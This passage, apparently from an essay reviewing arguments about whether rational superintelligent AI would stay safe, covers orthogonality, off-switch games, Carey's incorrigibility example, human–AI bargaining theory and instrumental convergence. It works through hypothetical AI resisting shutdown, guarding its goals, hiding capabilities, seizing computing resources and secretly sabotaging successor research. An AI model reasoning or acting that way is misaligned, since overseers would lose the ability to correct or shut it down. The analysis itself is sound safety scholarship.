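Müller and Cannon also consider a more drastic way to rescue the argument, which is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover better goals by reflecting. They object that human extinction would then count as a "risk" only from the point of view of people who dislike it. That may be true, but most people do dislike it, and they can sensibly want to avoid it without first deciding whether their preference is objectively correct.

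### Why a machine might keep a bad goal

Dung's main argument is that a machine with a bad final goal would usually have no reason to change it. Suppose Output, whose only goal is to produce as many tonnes as possible, can rewrite that goal. It has studied ethics and concludes that it ought to protect the town, as Health does. If it keeps its present goal, it will run the plant tonight and make an expected 940 tonnes. If it adopts Health's goal, it will stop the plant and make 700. Output has to judge the change by its present goal, and by that standard the change is worse because it would reduce expected production by 240 tonnes a night.

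In a short summary of the article, which has the same title, Dung gives a more human example. A football player who wants their team to win has a reason to keep wanting this, because otherwise they might join the other side and make their old team less likely to win. Dung allows for unusual cases in which changing a goal would serve it. For instance, if the owners were about to scrap Output unless it started caring about the town, changing its goal might save some production.

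One objection is that humans do revise their goals. People leave religions, give up ambitions and become vegetarians, often after thinking hard about what matters. Dung first answers that a machine's final goal might be more like a basic human drive than an ambition, and nobody reasons their way out of wanting to breathe or eat. This is only partly convincing, because hunger strikers refuse to eat on principle, although they still feel hungry. Dung's second answer is that people and machines may differ, because training sets the final goals of many AI systems through a process separate from the system's own reasoning.

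It also matters whether the machine's goals conflict. Output has one goal and can measure everything against it, whereas a person torn between career and family has to work out which matters more. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on their goals because the goals conflict. A machine with conflicting goals might do the same, and its goals might change a great deal as a result, but this argument doesn't imply that they would change for the better.

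The remaining premise is that seeing what one ought to do brings a motive to do it. Many philosophers accept only a weak version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other desires can still outweigh this motive. A machine might not be normal in the relevant way. Dung therefore grants the strong version for the sake of argument. On this version, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it.

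The usual test case is the amoralist, a person who fully understands moral arguments but does not care. An example would be a professor of ethics who gives wise advice and writes excellent papers but feels no pull towards acting on any of it. Philosophers who accept the strong premise do not usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that when the professor calls something wrong, this is not a genuine moral judgement, and is perhaps only a report of what other people call wrong. Likewise, a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting."

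A defender of moral convergence could reply that such a machine would not be a true superintelligence, because it would lack moral knowledge. This saves the argument by changing its subject. A machine that was better than us at engineering, strategy and persuasion could be extremely dangerous even if it didn't count as a superintelligence.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton proposes that an agent might have to learn ethics in the course of learning everything else. This is more modest than the claim that reason forces an intelligent agent to be good, and it may be harder to answer. To become intelligent, a system must learn to notice what matters in a situation and respond to it. If learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other, then a concern for ethics "could be a deep feature of artificial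 systems" with high general intelligence, and removing it might seriously damage their other abilities. Dung reports that Railton draws on evidence about psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

Dung's reply to Railton is again that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This reply is weaker here than against Müller and Cannon because, if Railton is right about learning, a machine might acquire the motivation along with the ability, even though the two are logically independent. Whether it would depends on what "responding" to an ethical consideration involves. A con artist responds very skilfully to other people's fear and loneliness without caring about their welfare. An intelligent machine would certainly have to notice that people were suffering, but it is much less clear that it would have to care.

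Both sides can use psychopaths as evidence, so they don't settle the matter. Railton cites their deficits as a sign that thinking and caring go together, while Dung mentions them as possible cases of people who know what is right and feel no motivation to do it. Psychopaths are also human, with brains that evolved for living in groups, so we may learn little about machines from them.

Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, makes a similar argument from history. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, he argues, we could not see education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. He thinks that academics who supported the Nazis were mostly second-rate, with a few exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg, and that the greatest scientists despised Hitler's ideology. He also finds it odd that the paperclip AI of the stories would master moral philosophy to deceive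 people but never use it to question its own instructions. He grants that such a machine is possible, but denies that it is the obvious thing to expect.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, as Einstein was, and needed no special moral insight to see what was wrong with Hitler. Armstrong's list of brilliant people with terrible ethics includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics and a committed Nazi, and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. Even if Aaronson is right that education tends to improve people, this may be because most people already have some sympathy for others and education shows them who else deserves it. If so, education would not improve a machine that began with no sympathy.

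Language models are a better test of this view than German physicists. Much of the human writing they learn from consists of people explaining what they care about and why. This gives Railton's suggestion some support, since nobody has to teach these models ethics as a separate subject. But they also learn from the same writing how people lie and manipulate each other.

Dung tentatively offers some evidence on the other side. Developers train most leading systems partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one such as the score in a video game. If the reward determines the final goal, then skill and goals are independent in practice as well as in principle. Dung leaves open whether this is also true of more general abilities. Perhaps only certain rewards can produce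 a system that handles a wide range of real tasks, in which case we could infer something about its goals from its abilities.

### What is possible and what is likely

Much of this dispute gets easier once the participants say whether they are talking about what is possible or what is likely. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it conflicts with the view that a superintelligence *must* be moral, but not with the view that it would *probably* be moral. Railton and Aaronson can therefore both accept the thesis.

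The orthogonality thesis does not show that AI is likely to be dangerous either. An outcome can be possible but very unlikely, such as a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. They write that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". To support that, they need a claim about which goals AI development methods tend to produce, and orthogonality alone does not provide one. Armstrong concludes more cautiously that designers can't count on intelligence to supply good goals and will have to work on the goals directly.

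A person who relies on moral convergence for safety needs all three premises to be true, so their probabilities must be multiplied. Suppose this person is 65% confident that there are moral truths, 90% confident that a superintelligence would find them if they exist, and 40% confident that it would be moved strongly enough to obey them if it found them. The chance that all three premises are true is then about 23% (0.65 × 0.9 × 0.4). In the other 77% of cases, a machine could still behave well, but for other reasons, such as good training.

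People who fear AI need to reject only one of the premises. A moral sceptic can deny that there are moral truths. Dung can accept that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would know them, but deny that it would have to care about them. Müller and Cannon have to deny that a machine could be generally intelligent and still keep a final goal it could see was worthless. They are right that this would be strange behaviour in a person, but they haven't shown that the same is true of a machine.

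### Understanding what people meant

The argument from comprehension requires only that an intelligent machine would understand what people want, so it does not depend on moral truth. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, applies it to stories in which an AI takes an instruction too literally, such as the one about the dam. He calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In Pinker's view, the abilities to work out what a speaker means and to balance conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them.

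*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) develops the argument at greater length. The title refers to a scenario that Marcus, now a critic of such stories, described in 2012. In it, programmers tell an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore points out that we would call a person who proposed this plan insane, yet the story presents it as the work of a superintelligence.

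Loosemore thinks such stories depend on a hidden assumption, the "doctrine of logical infallibility". Any intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, that its concepts are vague and that its programmers make mistakes. If its programmers then told it that the dopamine plan plainly resulted from such a mistake, it could carry on only by treating its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore argues that a machine that ignored evidence in this way would presumably have done so all along, and would never have become intelligent enough to be a threat.

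If the machine's goal were to do what its programmers wanted, their protests would be excellent evidence that it had made a mistake. But suppose its goal is to maximise pleasure. It would have good reason to double-check whether the drip produces pleasure and whether another drug would work better. It could also fully agree that the programmers never wanted the drip, because that fact about them doesn't contradict anything it believes about pleasure.

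An earlier exchange concerned the same issue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *The Problem*, imagined an AI that learns to recognise human happiness from pictures of smiling faces. It seems to work well until it becomes powerful, and then it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky replied that people like Hibbard imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible being who reads over the program and corrects the programmers' mistakes. He argued that there is only the program, so if it gives smiley faces a high score, no separate being inside the AI will correct that.

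Programmers might try to solve this by telling the machine to do what they mean. Yudkowsky warned that they could also get that instruction wrong. If a machine were built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code, the easiest way might be to rewire their brains so that they were always satisfied. Loosemore finds this ridiculous, because a machine that had to check its plans with the programmers would have to check that one too. He is right if the machine follows a strict rule to ask first, since the rule would cover brain surgery. But Yudkowsky's warning holds for a machine that only tries to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, because asking first would give them a chance to say no.

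### A cure for cancer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because a person dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living human several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

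Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a superintelligence would act like this. A system might well do so if its makers had to write its goal as a formula and leave out everything else they cared about. But language models take instructions in ordinary words. Thorstad cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such models understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. Thorstad also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, by telling it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

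GPT-4o clearly understood what a person who asks for a cure for cancer wants. Pinker was right about this, and the old picture of a superintelligence that misses what people mean now looks dated. The evidence is against using Russell's example to show that a machine would misread a plain request.

But the system in Russell's example need not have misread anything. It could know that nobody wants a tumour, and use that knowledge to predict who will try to stop it. People are often in the same position. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, and that knowledge may have helped the lawyer find it. People who use contraception can understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they don't feel obliged to have more children.

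Thorstad's conversation is therefore better evidence about what GPT-4o understood than about what a more capable agent would do. A machine that wanted to save lives would have refused to give people tumours, but so would a machine that cared only about speed, if it realised that saying yes would get it switched off. The refusal alone therefore doesn't show which kind of machine gave it. It would be far-fetched to suspect GPT-4o of such cunning, so its refusal is some evidence that it had no wish to harm anyone, but this kind of evidence becomes weaker as machines become more intelligent.

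Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation counts against his argument, because if the two are separate, a machine can be smart enough to know what we meant without wanting to do it. Pinker can still say that engineers would give the machine the goal of doing what people mean, and would test it before trusting it with anything important. If a machine really had that goal, greater intelligence would be a safeguard, because the machine would get better at working out what we wanted. AI companies try to train this goal into their models, and the models are helpful on the whole, but developers have recorded cases in which models worked around rules they appeared to understand.

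## The view that restraint would be in a rational machine's interest

A machine that does not care what people want might still leave them alone because harming them would not benefit it. In September 2026, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would "also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". This could mean that the machine would see that people matter morally. It could also mean that people would be useful to it, or that fighting them would take many resources, in which case the prediction does not depend on moral truth or on the machine being kind.

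The more careful versions of this idea come from computer science, political science and law. A machine might let people overrule it because they know something it does not. It might trade with them because fighting is wasteful, and it might choose not to build a stronger successor because it fears what the successor would do.

### Letting people press the off switch

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested in a radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that would have a reason to allow it. This machine tries to do what is best for a particular human but is not sure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch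 itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off.

Suppose a household robot is considering cutting down an old tree to let more light into the house. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner would be pleased, which would make the act worth 10, and a 40% chance that the owner loves the tree, which would make it worth −20. Cutting down the tree without asking is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks and the owner decides correctly, the robot cuts down the tree only when doing so is worth 10, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

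Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns about the tree from the owner's decision and loses nothing by waiting for it. It would learn nothing about the tree from being turned off by lightning, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

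Real owners make mistakes, but an unsure robot can still benefit from asking an owner who is often wrong. If the owner gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking would be worth 5.3, and it would remain the best option until the owner was wrong about 43% of the time.

A robot has much less reason to ask first when it is confident about what its owner wants. Suppose it is 99% sure that the owner wants the light, and the owner still errs 5% of the time. Cutting down the tree at once is now worth (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × −20) = 9.7. Asking is worth only about 9.4, because the owner will sometimes stop a good plan by mistake, so the robot cuts down the tree without asking. At this level of confidence, it would ask only if the owner were wrong less than about 2% of the time.

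Sometimes a machine would be right to act without asking a person first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The worry is that a machine that knows adults well and reasons much better than they do may come to treat them like toddlers too. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use to them. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness grew when the machine had more actions to choose from.

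Later work relaxed some of the assumptions without removing the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's choice for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the machine a message about their preferences. If the human is not fully rational, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure this kind of machine accepts shutdown. These include that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the human has observed, neither of which is easy to guarantee.

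The original game also assumes that the robot can learn the human's wishes only from the human's decision. If the robot could learn them from old letters, it might disable the switch, read the letters and then decide for itself.

Above all, the argument covers only machines that are trying to do what the human wants. Output, the chemical-plant system, would gain nothing by asking the residents whether they wanted the plant to run. Even if it were very unsure what they would say, their answer would not affect how many tonnes the plant produced.

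### A machine that is unsure about the wrong things

Even a machine designed to serve people may have a faulty picture of what they value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen then. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are from the person's behaviour.)

In Carey's example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it believes the plan is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is uncertain, as it should be under the theory, but it prefers the plan in both cases, so nothing the human says can change its choice, including an order to shut down. The human loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5,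 and the most the human could gain is 2.

Carey then added a switch that works whatever the machine believes. This protects the human unless the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works, which a faulty machine will do if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because machines without the fault then shut themselves down too. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain machines "are no substitute for a working shutdown button", and prefers a small, separate shutdown module that people can check thoroughly and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

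This objection seems right. People most need an off switch when something unforeseen has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the machine's idea of what people want.

### Why rational enemies should make a deal

A machine that does not care what humans want might still prefer bargaining to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever go to war, given that war destroys things they could have shared.

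Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. Each could instead pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each of them. Both sides do better than fighting under any division that gives each more than $30. A stronger side can demand more, but both will still prefer some division to a fight.

Restraint can be in a machine's interest even if its goals are very different from people's. A machine that wants paperclips and people who want cars could divide up the world's steel. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that even two rational agents with completely incompatible goals would do better to hold a lottery, weighted by their strength, than to fight and suffer losses. The exception is agents that value each other's losses as ends in themselves.

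Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides may fail to agree. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or they may have private information about their strength and a reason to lie about it. He also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but thought the sides could usually settle these with money or other concessions. Powell (2006) argued that these disputes are also problems of trust.

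In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with ours. He argues that both kinds of failure would be especially likely between humans and machines.

### Promises that a growing machine cannot keep

Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed.

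This commitment problem gets worse when one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and a machine are dividing the use of the world's data centres, which is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight, the winner keeps everything from then on. Because the machine is improving, humans have a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year. Each side also loses 0.1 if they fight.

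Fighting now is worth (0.7 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.3 to the humans and (0.3 × 2) − 0.1 = 0.5 to the machine. Both would prefer to split the data centres 70:30 each year, which would give the humans 1.4 and the machine 0.6.

But next year the machine could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a fight, so it would not accept less than 0.8 in a deal, leaving at most 0.2 for the humans. Even if the machine gave them everything this year, peace would be worth at most 1.2 to them, which is less than the 1.3 they can expect from attacking now. The machine would promise to share next year, but the humans know that it would have a good reason to break its promise. So they attack, and both sides end up worse off than under the 70:30 split, even though neither is irrational, malicious or wrong about the odds.

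Preventive wars may be common. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He expects AI to produce unusually large and fast shifts in power, because AI systems improve with more training data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help improve their successors.

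Goldstein also sees the off switch as a commitment problem. A machine that agreed to have one would become weaker, and so less able to insist on the rest of the deal. He compares this to a dispute over strategic high ground, where whoever gives way becomes easier to attack.

A slower shift in power would make peace easier. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 50%, they could expect 0.4 from a fight next year, so the machine would have to offer them at least that much. The machine could keep the peace by letting them have everything this year, since peace would then be worth at least 1.4 to them. For this reason Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, though somebody would have to enforce the limit.

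### Misjudging the other side

Disagreement about who would win can also rule out a deal. If both sides in the $100 dispute are certain of victory, each expects to make $80 by fighting, and no division of $100 gives both $80. Rational opponents could correct each other's estimates by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep an advantage in battle.

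Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses, while the Russians believed that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese could not simply announce that their army was excellent, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Humans and machines would have even less evidence about who would win a war. Goldstein notes that they have never fought before, and that a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't predict the outcome. Some people might refuse to believe that a machine could win. A machine that hid its abilities couldn't use them as leverage in bargaining, but revealing them too early might provoke an attack while it was still weak.

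Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI systems might be hard to limit if one started. Human enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side expects the other to respect them too. AI systems might have no civilians, and their data centres might be inside human cities. One of his remedies is to give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would at least have a border to recognise.

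*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. But the theory gives little reason to expect restraint from machines far stronger than us. Goldstein leaves such machines out of the analysis because, as the gap in power widens, the stronger side loses very little by fighting and so has little reason to bargain.

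### Contracts with machines

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal remedy. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would benefit from replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the law would support the company. An AI that understood this would have a reason to disempower people before they could act, and people who understood that would have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

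They argue that promising not to shut AI systems down would not solve the problem, because people could break the promise later, and nobody could enforce a peace treaty after one side had destroyed the other. Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI would not help much either if it already expects to be deleted. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI might then supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would have a reason to keep the peace because conflict would end the prospect of many more deals.

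Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, suffering such an attack is worth 0, and fighting each other is worth 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether or not it expects the other to attack. If contracts allow trade that raises the value of peace to 10, a side that expects peace does better by staying peaceful. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, because 1 is better than 0. In this example, contracts make peace possible, but both sides still need some reason to expect it.

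In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib explained that the argument assumes AIs whose goals partly overlap with ours, not AIs whose goals are completely opposed to ours. It also concerns AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of winning a fight but would risk a lot by starting one. Salib and Goldstein think the period in which AIs have moderate power could be long. Even if machines became better than people at everything, their time might be so valuable that they would still benefit from leaving some work to people.

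People might be worth employing and still not be safe. They also use land and energy, and a machine that could easily seize these might value them more than anything people could make for it. Property rights might also speed up the shift in power by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. The comparison with corporations is reassuring partly because corporations still need people.

### A machine's reasons to fear its successor

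In many stories of AI catastrophe, a machine repeatedly improves itself until nobody can control it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a rational machine would hesitate to improve itself for the same reasons that people should hesitate to build it. A more capable successor might have different goals and might see its predecessor as an obstacle. Salib imagines a paperclip AI that builds a stronger machine to collect steel, and realises its mistake when the new machine starts dismantling the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on.

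The paperclip AI could try to give its successor the same goal, but the two will compete for steel if each counts only the paperclips it makes itself. The paperclip AI's true goal may also differ from the one its programmers rewarded. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which required a key. Later, given twice as many keys as chests, the system went on collecting keys it could not use, as if it had come to value the keys themselves. A machine that learned its goals this way might not be able to find them among the billions of numbers in its network, let alone copy them into a successor.

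Whether a machine would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and making a successor share its goals. Salib thinks that seeing the danger is the easiest, since most people can do it, and that controlling a successor's goals is the hardest. A machine of roughly human ability would therefore stop and wait until it could control its successor's goals. In 2024 he predicted that progress would level off for a time at around the human level, at least if AIs could influence it. Progress has not paused, but people still make most of the decisions, so this is a poor test of what AIs would choose.

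*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Some improvements may also be fairly safe for the machine. For example, it could run on faster hardware without changing its goals, or its goal could be simple enough to copy. Salib replies that building better hardware would give people time to notice, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities anyway.

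Whether a machine should build a successor depends on how much it would risk by doing so. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal without a successor. A successor would achieve 1,000 units if it shared the goal and none if it did not. The machine should build the successor if the chance that it shares the goal is more than 10%. If the machine's owners are about to replace it, so that it expects to achieve only 20 units, any chance above 2% is enough. Salib's argument is therefore weakest for machines that expect people to replace them soon, and AI companies replace their models often.

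Salib recognises that AIs might also fear the successors that people build. He suggests that AIs could prevent this work by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and producing misleading results, and that doing so might save humanity from superintelligence. It might, but AIs that secretly sabotage their makers' research are already out of their makers' control.

### When sensible choices add up to a disaster

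Even if every AI preferred a world without more powerful successors, each might still build one because it expected the others to. People are already in a similar trap. Salib thinks AIs could avoid it more easily than people, since there might be only a few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. But agents that can cooperate this well could also cooperate against us.

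In a simple example, ten companies are developing advanced AI. Racing is worth 5 to a company, but each company that races adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which every company would lose 100. By racing, a company gains 5 and increases its own expected loss by 1, so it races. When all ten race, each gains 5 but has an expected loss of 10. They would all be better off if none raced, but a company that stopped alone would give up 5 to reduce its expected loss by 1. Everyone outside the companies shares the danger without getting the 5.

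This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Salib suggests that the real race may instead be a stag hunt, in which each developer would rather hold back as long as the others do. The answer depends partly on what the developers believe. A company that expects the winner to dominate the market wants to win, but one that expects the winner to die with everyone else would prefer that nobody win. Trustworthy information about what rivals are doing may be enough to stop the race if it is a stag hunt, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to penalize cheating.

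Leading developers tried to slow the AI race in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Franzen, Amodei called for cooperation between companies and between countries, and for more outside observers. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) reported in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly co-signed the essay and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did so more cautiously. The White House objected to the proposal, and Beijing denounced it as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook".

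The signatures are some evidence that the companies would rather slow down together than race, but signing an essay requires little of them. Goertzel thinks that sincere worry in the industry is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest", and traces this to human evolution, which favored both looking after oneself and making sacrifices for the tribe. Even perfectly clear-headed executives would face the same incentives to race, so the race can be explained without this account of human motives. Self-interest still matters in designing a slowdown, because freezing everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead.

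Outside observers could help by showing each company whether its rivals were keeping to the agreed pace, but they could do little about a government that refused to join. The race between governments also resembles the dispute over the data centres, because a country that expects to fall permanently behind may do better by attacking while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this creates a significant risk of war before any country develops superintelligence. A slowdown that rival governments could verify would reduce that risk, so the objections from Washington and Beijing probably matter more than the signatures.

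## The view that rational agents with the wrong goals are dangerous

The arguments for restraint are strongest for an AI agent that shares people's goals, or one that is too weak to achieve its own without their help. People who fear an AI catastrophe mostly worry about an agent that has different goals and is capable enough to achieve them. They argue that such an agent, whatever its goals, would have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, and that people would then be in its way. On this view, it could be dangerous without being malicious or reasoning badly. They also think developers could easily build one by accident, because current training methods give them poor control over the goals a system ends up with.

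### What almost any goal requires

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published 2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. It describes several "drives", or tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract them. The AI would try to improve itself, protect itself from harm and its goals from change, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

In 2012 Bostrom drew up a similar list that included better technology as a separate item, and he called the general claim instrumental convergence. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge an agent feels and might struggle to resist. In his version, an agent only has to notice that something would help it reach its goal.

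Survival is the simplest case. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, although adults at his lectures have angrily objected to it.

The argument assumes that the goal extends into the future and that the agent could help to achieve it. It also applies less to any single copy of a program. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that an AI might spread copies of itself as insurance. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

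An agent also has a reason to protect its present goals. The chess robot would resist being reprogrammed to play draughts, for the same reason that Output, the chemical-plant system, would refuse to adopt Health's goal. Bostrom thinks that for a software agent, keeping its goals matters even more than survival, since an exact copy with the same goal would pursue it just as well as the original, while the original with a new goal would not.

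He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect its code to confirm this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. That could solve the problem in the data-centre example, in which people attacked because the machine couldn't bind itself to share later. But people would need to read the machine's goals, which they can't yet do reliably.

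Self-improvement serves most goals because an agent that predicts and plans better is more likely to succeed. But how much intelligence is worth having depends on the goal and the situation. Bostrom discusses the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Salib argues that a machine might also avoid improving itself if it expects that an improved successor would not share its goals.

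Resources are useful for much the same reason, since energy, money, materials and computing power can all serve many different purposes. The chess robot could play better if it ran its programs on more computers, so it would have a reason to break into other people's. Even an agent with a modest goal could benefit from extra resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has no better use for the resources.

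Checking usually does use up resources, and so does taking things from people who want to keep them. Bostrom says that agents that can't easily gain resources, or that have rivals as strong as they are, may not find it worthwhile to try. He worries about what happens when those conditions change. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because that produces the most digits. If it one day expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

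### Whether to resist being switched off

An agent has to weigh a reason to survive against its other reasons. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1, and its owner is about to switch it off. If it complies, it gets 0. Resisting gives it a 50% chance of staying on and finishing the task, which is worth 0.5, so it resists.

The agent's designers could train it to dislike resisting. If it counts resistance as a loss of 0.6, whether or not it works, resisting is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the agent complies. But if the owner gives the agent a task it values at 10, resisting is worth (0.5 × 10) − 0.6 = 4.4, and it resists again.

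| Value of the task | Chance that resisting works | Dislike of resisting | Value of resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | Resist |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | −0.1 | Comply |
| 10 | 50% | 0.6 | 4.4 | Resist |
| 1 | 90% | 0.6 | 0.3 | Resist |

The agent makes no mistakes in these cases and bears nobody ill will. Its choice depends on how much it values the task compared with how much it dislikes resisting, and on its chance of success. In the last row it has the same values as when it complied, and is only better at resisting. An owner who tested the agent while it was weak would have seen it comply, and could easily have concluded that it always would.

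The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar point about people in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Pinker joked that we already know of an advanced intelligence that doesn't turn into a ruthless conqueror, namely women. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on their opportunities as well as their characters. Most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

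Designers might make the agent dislike resistance so much that no task could outweigh it, or train it never to consider resisting at all. Carlsmith accepts this is possible, and expects developers to train strongly against any power-seeking they can see. But he thinks it would be a "delicate dance" to build an agent that understands how power would help it, pursues a bad goal, and consistently fails to connect the two.

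### How training can produce the wrong goals

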